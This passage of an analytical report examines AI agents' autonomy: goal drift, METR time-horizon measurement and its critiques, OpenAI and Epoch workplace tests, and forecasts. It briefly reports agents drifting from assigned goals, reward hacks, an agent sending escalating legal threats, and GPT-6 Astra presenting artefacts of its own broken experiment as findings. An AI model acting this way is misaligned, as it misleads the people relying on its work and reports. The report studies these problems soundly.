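When an agent runs a shop, it is hard to tell a changed goal from bad judgement. Rauno Arike and colleagues tested for changed goals more directly in 2025, with agents that traded stocks in a simulation. Each agent's instructions gave it one goal, and messages during the run pushed it towards a competing one. In a harder version, the agent worked on a different goal for some time and then had to return to the first. All the models drifted from their original goal to some extent. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a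 supporting scaffold, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue the pattern of earlier actions as the context lengthened. This tendency resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in sums, except that here the model copies a purpose instead of a mistake. It explains how an agent can drift while its instructions are still in the context.

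Achyutha Menon and colleagues repeated the trading experiment with newer models in 2026 and found that most of them kept to their goal, even under deliberate pressure. But when a strong model took over partway through a run in which a weaker model had already drifted, it often continued in the same direction. On long jobs, agents regularly take over from one another, and an agent that reads its predecessor's notes may adopt its priorities along with the facts. The experiments cover hours of work at most and test clearly written goals, whereas a manager's wishes are usually vaguer and change over time.

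### How breakdowns grow with the length of a task

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured how agents' performance changes as tasks get longer. They wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing that would take a human from under five minutes to over two hours. They ran ten open models three times on each task, with two scaffolds, for 23,392 runs in total. Agents received credit for the parts of a task they completed. In programming, the average credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so length alone doesn't determine how much performance suffers.

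Khanal and colleagues also divided the variance of success rates on long tasks by the variance on short ones. The ratio was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middling ones, and they read a high ratio as a sign of ability. Some of this difference follows from arithmetic. If an agent always succeeds at a share *p* of tasks and always fails the rest, the variance across tasks is *p*(1 − *p*). A strong model that completes 95% of short tasks and 50% of long ones then has a ratio of 5.3, while a weaker model that completes 50% and 20% has a ratio of 0.64. The ratio measures variation between tasks, so it doesn't show that an agent becomes less predictable when it repeats the same long task.

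To detect breakdowns, Khanal and colleagues calculated the entropy of the last five tool calls at each point in a run. Entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of calls that went to each tool. Five calls to one tool score 0, and calls to five different tools score the maximum of 1.61. A sudden jump to a high score counts as a breakdown. The strongest models broke down most often, in up to 19% of runs, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to these models' more ambitious plans.

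The detector may also count some ambitious plans as breakdowns, since a varied plan uses varied tools. It would miss a common kind of collapse, too. Claude 3.5 Haiku spent the end of one Vending-Bench run sending a supplier ever more extreme legal threats, and an agent that only sends emails has an entropy of 0. The 19% is therefore a rough figure, and because it comes from tasks of a few hours, it is weak evidence of how agents perform over weeks.

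### Whether agents have to learn on the job

In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that the main obstacle to useful agents was the lack of continual learning. He had spent about a hundred hours getting models to rewrite transcripts, choose clips and help with essays for his podcast. He rated their work five out of ten, and it didn't improve because he had no way to give them lasting feedback. He wrote that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never held the instrument.

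Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032, though he shortened his timelines in November 2026. His argument applies even to models that reason well, just as a brilliant new employee would be hard to use if they forgot everything each evening.

One reply is that models can learn within the context window. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in early 2026 that a million tokens could hold days or more of what a person learns at work, and that making windows longer was an engineering problem. Patel had already noticed that a model picked up his preferences well by the end of a long session, but he complained that it lost them when the session ended. Longer windows postpone this loss but cost more to run, and they help only if the model can use a long history as effectively as a short one.

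Written memory is an easier solution. Patel doubted that notes could capture skills that people find hard to put into words, and thought they worked best for code. Programming has an advantage because the program itself is a complete record of the work so far, which an agent can read and run. The evidence outside programming is discouraging. Khanal and colleagues found that, for each of their ten models, adding a memory scaffold either lowered scores on long tasks or made no difference. They tested one fairly simple design on open models, so a better design with a stronger model may well help.

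Developers could instead update the model's weights using the results of its work. The programming company Cursor did this in 2025 with the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, retraining it several times a day on which suggestions people accepted. Cursor had hundreds of millions of requests a day to learn from, and it found out almost immediately how people responded to each one. An agent that carries out thirty database migrations produces only thirty examples, and the results of some aren't known for months. Training on so few examples may also damage abilities the model already had, and a company may not want its records to shape a model that its competitors use.

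Events since June 2025 have partly contradicted Patel. Agents have become very useful in programming, and OpenAI's agents have reached the level of a research intern, without learning continually from their work. Continual learning may still be necessary in jobs where most of what an employee knows isn't written down. That is true of much office work, and it was certainly true of Claudius's month with its customers.

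### Long runs that worked

Some agents have worked for a long time and produced something worthwhile. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen agents write a C compiler over about two weeks, at a cost of roughly $20,000. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions, each of which began with an empty context, so the agent read progress files to learn the state of the project. Agents claimed tasks by creating small files, to avoid duplicating work. The compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build Linux.

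The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini wrote and improved the tests they used to find what to fix. When all sixteen agents got stuck on the same fault in Linux, he changed the tests so that each could work on a different part. The project shows that agents can use notes and shared files to keep to a goal for two weeks. But the tests also gave them an exact reminder of that goal in every session, which few jobs provide.

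In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that nobody yet knew what the new system does. The agents did at most about 20,000 hours of work in total, but none had to hold its goal for longer than 21 hours. Searching many databases also divides easily into separate pieces, so it may be closer to METR's thousand one-hour problems than to a single task in which every step depends on the last.

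How much people steered the search is in dispute. Anthropic presented the discovery as led by Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery essentially matched unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. If people did choose where to look, the agents still did a day of searching on a scale no laboratory could staff, but people had supplied the part of the goal that was hardest to hold to.

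## How long a task agents can finish when success can be checked automatically

Carlini's agents could run a test after every change to see whether the compiler still worked. METR measures time horizons on tasks that can also be checked automatically. An agent gets written instructions, works without help, and submits a result that a program scores as a pass or a failure. A pass therefore counts as autonomous work in the strict sense, although someone had to define the task precisely enough for a program to score it.

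### How METR measures a time horizon

In January 2026, METR introduced a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals to do it as quickly as they can, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If three engineers succeed in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60 minutes. If METR has no usable times for a task, an expert estimates its length.

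Each agent then attempts every task, usually six to eight times. METR's staff review suspicious runs for reward hacks, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length. For a task of length *t*, it gives

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

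The formula gives a success probability of one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent attempts each of three tasks ten times. It succeeds eight times at a 15-minute task, five times at a one-hour task and twice at a four-hour task. A curve with *h* = 60 minutes and β = 1 passes through all three points, so the agent's 50% horizon is an hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. With the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes if β were 2 and under four minutes if β were 0.5.

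Real results don't fit a curve exactly, so METR's software finds the *h* and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks. To calculate confidence intervals, it draws random samples of the families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve to each sample.

### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised the tasks in January 2026, raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The trend since 2019 stayed the same, but the trend since 2023 became steeper, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Some of the faster growth therefore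 comes from the change in tasks, but horizons measured on the old tasks had already been doubling every 109 days since 2024.

METR published another version on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and it includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information.

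| Version | Period or models | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | about 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | about 7 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |
| November 2026 | frontier models | about 3.6 months | about 10 times |

The November figure of about 110 days falls between the two from January. Growth has evidently remained fast, but these figures don't show it speeding up again during 2026.

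The January revision gave these horizons, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

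Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and according to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal's figure is rounded, has no uncertainty interval, and presumably refers to 50% success. In January, Cotra gave only a one-in-five chance that the longest horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year. Her revised guess of more than 100 hours now looks high, though OpenAI has released a newer model since GPT-6 Astra.

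### What a horizon of a week would mean

A one-week horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not the agent's running time. METR compares the professionals it timed to new hires or freelance contractors, who know nothing about the project beyond the instructions. The engineer who built a company's customer database might finish in a morning what takes such a contractor a week, so an agent with a one-week horizon can't necessarily do a week of that engineer's work.

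The agent also could not do half of all jobs. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. If an agent could finish 40-hour tasks in software but its horizon was a hundred times shorter in another field, it could finish only 24-minute tasks in that field. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score.

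Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are too tidy to represent even programming work. Kwa and colleagues had rated tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a test, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been the headline result. The 30% describes models from early 2025 or before, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now, but the objection to using tidy tasks still applies. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real work, but replies that it has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels.

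The 50% success rate is an average over tasks. GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon were mostly all-or-nothing, and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. When a model repeated a task, its runs all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Success on one week-long task is therefore weak evidence that the agent can do a different one.

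### How firm the numbers are

METR has very few long tasks, so a few results can change a strong model's horizon substantially. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In a research note from March 2026, METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them, and METR suggests that Opus 4.6 is simply good at that type of problem. METR included longer tasks in the November version to address the shortage.

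The human times are also uncertain. Fithian reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time and rely on an expert's estimate. According to METR's note, 80% of single timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Because of these errors, METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. One attempt to correct for this lowered those horizons by about 30%, but according to the note, the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

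Such errors affect the trend much less. If every task took people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less robust, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who would have taken the longest often don't finish and so are left out of METR's average.

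ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and its estimate of the growth in time horizons would be too low.

The choice of curve matters most for the strongest models, which succeed at all but a few of the tasks. METR tried a range of reasonable alternatives on Opus 4.6 and found that its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Opus 4.6 also occasionally fails a very easy task, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter. When METR changed the data so that the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was strictly better. The flattening probably also accounts for some of the gap between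 the two horizons, which is wider than it would be if every task carried the same constant risk of failure.

METR replies that reasonable curves mostly give results inside its published intervals, and that the selection of tasks causes more uncertainty than the mathematics. This is a fair defence of the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon is less reliable. Zhao cites an analysis by a researcher named Moss in which the 80% horizon changes about tenfold depending on whether it refers to a typical task of a given length or averages over all tasks of that length. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles, recommends treating horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than measurements of a mechanism inside the model.

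In an October 2026 reanalysis, Fithian questions METR's scale. METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian's more flexible curve rises at a nearly steady rate except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows them as equal. The new curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's type of curve on all of Fithian's twelve measures. METR had already tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each model.

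Fithian doesn't dispute the exponential growth. Estimating each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, showed almost the same trend as METR's chart. But difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length beyond 30 hours. If the new week-long tasks include another range of lengths over which difficulty barely rises, a model could get through that range quickly and appear to have improved much more than it had.

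### How much of the growth came from reasoning training

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the faster trend began around the same year, so the timing fits the belief that autonomy follows reasoning. But horizons had been growing exponentially since GPT-2 in 2019, long before developers trained language models to reason in this way. Over the two years after o1, the old trend would have produced about 11-fold growth, while doubling every 3.6 months gives about 100-fold. The roughly ninefold difference reflects everything that changed, including reasoning training. Reasoning training could account for more growth than that, because the old trend might have slowed without it.

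On the January tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and o3, a reasoning model released eleven months later, had one of about two hours. The old trend would account for only a threefold rise over that time. But much of the actual rise fell within the flat stretch in Fithian's analysis, where longer tasks are barely harder, so the arrival of reasoning models looks more dramatic on METR's chart than it was.

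Later models provide better evidence because they start above that region. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled every 3.7 months, and the flat stretch can't explain this faster trend.

According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training made up a sizable share of computing spending. A slowdown would make sense then because a company that devotes 1% of its computing budget to reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without a larger budget, while one that already devotes half can only double it. METR's November figure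 shows no slowdown yet.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. METR measured the speedup on a general index of capabilities, not on time horizons, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An acceleration that began in late 2025 can't explain why time horizons started growing faster in 2024, though it might explain why their growth hasn't slowed since. Reasoning training would still deserve some of the credit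 in that case, because the agents doing the research are reasoning models.

The gains from reinforcement learning may not all support the belief, because developers also use it to give agents practice at acting, for example by having them edit files and run tests until a program works. If that practice produced most of the gain, acting takes more than reasoning, tools and a loop, and models had to learn it separately. To find out, a developer would have to train one copy of a model only on reasoning problems and another on agent tasks as well, then run both on METR's tasks. The closest experiment is Sinha and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning version. The reasoning version could carry out far more steps, which supports the belief, but the steps were additions rather than agent tasks.

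The belief has done well on tasks whose success can be checked automatically. A prediction in September 2024 that agents would soon complete day-long programming tasks alone would have come true within a year and a half, if half the attempts were allowed to fail. The strong version of the belief is about reliable autonomy, which requires a higher success rate. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 9 to 12 hours and an 80% horizon of one to two hours, depending on how its careless failures are treated. If both keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will succeed at 80% of tasks of a given length roughly eight to thirteen months after they first succeed at half of them. That is fast enough for the strong version if an 80% success rate is enough, as it often is when a program can reject the failures and the agent can try again.

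## How agents do at real work, where success is harder to check

Most work has no program that can reject a failed attempt, which is part of why an agent usually does worse at it than its scores on checkable tasks suggest. Another reason is that whoever writes a benchmark task has to do a good part of the job first. To turn the overnight migration into a benchmark task, they would have to decide what counts as success, which means finding out that business customers share accounts and that the "last contact" column doesn't hold what its name suggests. In an office, the request is just "move the customer database", and the agent has to discover these things itself.

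Checkable tasks also provide quick feedback. An agent that can run tests as it works finds out within seconds that a change has failed, while the company learns about the problem with the marketing permissions from complaints weeks later.

A test also scores only what its author thought to test. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark for programming agents, gives them bugs reported in real open-source projects and runs automated tests to check whether their changes fix the bugs. METR found that maintainers of such projects would reject about half of the changes that pass. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to poor code quality and breaches of a project's conventions.

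Maintainers also reject many changes that people write, and an agent could often fix the problem after a comment or two, but each comment is an intervention. If maintainers rejected half of all passing work regardless of task length, even an agent that passed every test would succeed only half the time, so it would have no 80% time horizon.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

For its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify real tasks that its staff had given to agents as successes or failures, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could distort the success rate considerably. For example, if agents succeed at 46 of 100 tasks with a clear outcome, and another 40 tasks have no clear outcome, the true success rate across all 140 could be anywhere from 33% to 61%. The unclear cases probably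 include a lot of work that depends on judgement.

OpenAI's second report, published on 18 November, used an updated method that counted only tasks agents finished without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

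Success rates vary widely between types of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Ease of checking alone doesn't seem to explain this gap, since a program can test and time inference code, while deciding whether a training run looks unhealthy takes some judgement. Perhaps monitoring is easier because the agent only has to notice and report a problem, whereas new code has to fit into a large system that other people built.

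OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work, monitoring and inference code, and got no better at either. If monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 39%, the overall success rate would still rise from 30% to 46%. But in September, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. The figures also exclude tasks that nobody delegates, including most high-level planning.

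Researchers value the agents highly even though the agents fail at more than half of these tasks when left alone. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, and respondents were presumably not considering giving up their own jobs. In interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement.

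### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with what benchmarks predict. Google's data came from its documentation for the model Gemini 4 Argon. For the benchmark predictions, Naam took each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and converted it into a METR time horizon.

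At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as in Google's. The best models available on 1 September had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

METR's own curve also gives a figure close to twelve minutes, though that sounds too short for agents that finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. The table shows the curve fitted to OpenAI's percentages, assuming typical lengths of 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes for the two groups of tasks.

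| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope of the curve, β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, but the 80% horizon hardly grew. Agents became much better at long tasks but still failed too many short ones to raise the 80% horizon much. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks predicted.

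The 80% calculation is fragile because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded at 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for that month would have been under six minutes, and the apparent standstill would have been nearly a threefold rise.

### Objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam takes up is that some of the tasks were impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to implement an idea that cannot work, or to fix a fault on a machine it cannot access. METR's tasks, in contrast, have solutions. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at no more than 80% of them, so its 80% horizon would be close to zero.

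If even 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's October data were impossible, agents' 80% horizon on the rest would be about 33 minutes, twice the estimate in the table. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 77 minutes, and Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to roughly sevenfold. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it. An employer would also want to know how often an agent recognises an impossible task and stops.

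Another objection is that the index being converted to hours was not designed to predict time horizons. Horizons have grown exponentially while index scores have risen more steadily, so an error of a few points in the index can change the estimate in hours several-fold. In this case the conversion seems reasonable. The 33-fold gap implies a benchmark horizon of six to seven hours at 80% success. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put Astra's 80% horizon at seven to ten hours.

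The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That would help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best models from any company with what OpenAI and Google observed with their own. It wouldn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam matched the models in those comparisons. Anthropic's own agents might still do much better at real work than these ratios suggest, but outsiders can't check. METR saw internal evidence at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of it, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

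Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's research and development in February and 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The figure can't be compared with OpenAI's intervention-free success rate.

METR's hours and OpenAI's may also differ because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the code and would finish sooner. If so, the agents are better than their internal horizons suggest, though an employer choosing between an agent and an experienced employee would still care about how long the employee would take.

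### Work that only people can judge

Kinniment and colleagues included some judgement-heavy tasks in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Yet Newsroom America reports that METR also rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These judgements can both be true if a design is competent but doesn't measure anything METR needs to know. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

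Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested models on work its own employees do regularly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the models on five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects, against the standards Epoch sets for people. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

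Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. The experiment finished without an error message, so a test that checked only whether it had produced results would have passed it.

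Fable 5.1 did badly at making a graphic, despite having many examples of Epoch's style. It crammed in too much information, while Epoch's designer produced a simple chart from the same request. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Removing the task is sensible if Epoch wants to know what it still needs people for, but it makes the test a poor measure of progress. If Epoch drops each task once a model can do it, the test will contain only tasks that models fail, however much they improve.

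Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two new ones. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A general score can therefore be a poor guide to a model's usefulness in a particular workplace. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

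By November, agents were at least contributing ideas at OpenAI. Interviewees there credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better at coming up with ideas. These recollections are less reliable than a controlled test, and they don't show how many of the agents' other suggestions people had to discard.

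### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

Among tasks that people judge, agents have improved most at freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index*, introduced in October 2025, tests agents on 240 paid freelance projects in 23 fields. An agent succeeds on a project if people judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

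Some of the agents' progress must have been in the quality of their work, which no program had scored. According to a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, 35.7% of the original failures were incomplete or malformed, and 45.6% were complete but below professional standard. A program could catch many of the incomplete ones. But if every incomplete or malformed project had become a success and nothing else had changed, the score would have risen only to about 37%.

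The projects are still easier to hand over than most office jobs. A client has written down what they want and supplied the necessary files, and another person has shown that the work is possible. The freelancer doesn't have to attend meetings or maintain the result for a year. Agents' work only has to be good on the day of delivery, so the index provides little evidence about whether they can persist over weeks. A client who hired Fable 5.2 for every project would receive inferior work more than half the time, and might not know which projects to reject.

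### A lasting divide or a delay

These results could mean that agents built with current methods will remain worse at judgement-heavy work than at checkable tasks. They could also mean that agents are improving at both in the same way, with judgement-heavy work a few years behind.

The argument that agents will keep doing worse on work that is hard to check rests on how models learn. Reinforcement learning requires a verdict on every attempt, and on judgement-heavy work that verdict has to come from another model or from a person, who is slow and expensive. Models are currently weak judges. They are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and a model that rates its own output above better human work would, as a judge, reward the faults it already has. Developers could train better judges, but they would need good verdicts to do it. People can supply some, and judging may take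 less skill than doing the work, so the shortage of good verdicts makes the method harder to use but doesn't rule it out.

The case for a delay rests on the rate of improvement. Freelance scores rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and models went from clearly below METR's bar on evaluation design to just above it over a similar period. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at the 3.6-month rate on METR's tasks and about two years at the five-month rate estimated from OpenAI's data. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tasks. Agents seem to have had about the same horizon on OpenAI's real work 20 months later.

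That conversion assumes that the 80% horizon on real work will start doubling, and OpenAI's data don't clearly show this yet. If it stays near 15 minutes for another year while the 50% horizon keeps growing, a lasting divide will look much more likely, at least for work that needs high reliability. Seven months of figures are too few to settle this, especially since the tasks changed and the curve is estimated.

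The evidence that agents' autonomy will catch up with their reasoning is strongest where someone has already specified the work. Only people could judge the freelance projects, but each came with a client's brief, and agents improved at them very quickly. Epoch's research tasks left more decisions to the models, which settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying what mattered. Agents may therefore have more trouble working out for themselves what needs doing than doing work that only people can judge. If their autonomy continues to lag behind their reasoning, it may be on tasks that leave those decisions to them.

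## What the gap implies for timelines

People who have read the same evidence disagree by more than ten years about when agents will be able to decide for themselves what needs doing. Some discount every forecast of quick autonomy because so many have been wrong. Others expect the gap between reasoning and autonomy to close suddenly, and a third group expects it to last.

### Discounting forecasts because earlier ones failed

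The argument from past failures is short:

1. Since the 1950s, experts have predicted that machines would soon work unattended, and most of their dates were too early.
2. Today's forecasters rely on the same kind of evidence, a machine that reasons impressively.
3. So today's dates are probably too early as well.

Karpathy's estimate that employee-like agents will take a decade rests largely on this argument, since he reached it by reflecting on 15 years of other people's predictions.

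The record only partly supports the argument for longer timelines. Autonomy has taken longer than forecast in robots, cars and office agents, but recent forecasts underestimated coding agents. A forecaster who treats driverless cars as the closest precedent will add years to a timeline, but may subtract some if they use coding agents instead.

Today's evidence is probably also different from what Simon had. The Logic Theorist and Shakey reasoned only within limits that people had set, and Simon had no measured trend to extend. Forecasters now have measurements going back to 2019. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of progress, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Forecasters with a trend to extend can still be too optimistic. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025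 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled fairly compelling arguments that agents might have a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, when GPT-5's was just over two hours.

Someone who accepts both premises still has to decide how many years to add. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made many dated predictions in *AI 2027*, which offer a way to estimate this. In their scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the same events would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Adjusting for this scenario's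 record therefore adds about a year, while adjusting for Simon's would add decades.

### Expecting the gap to close suddenly

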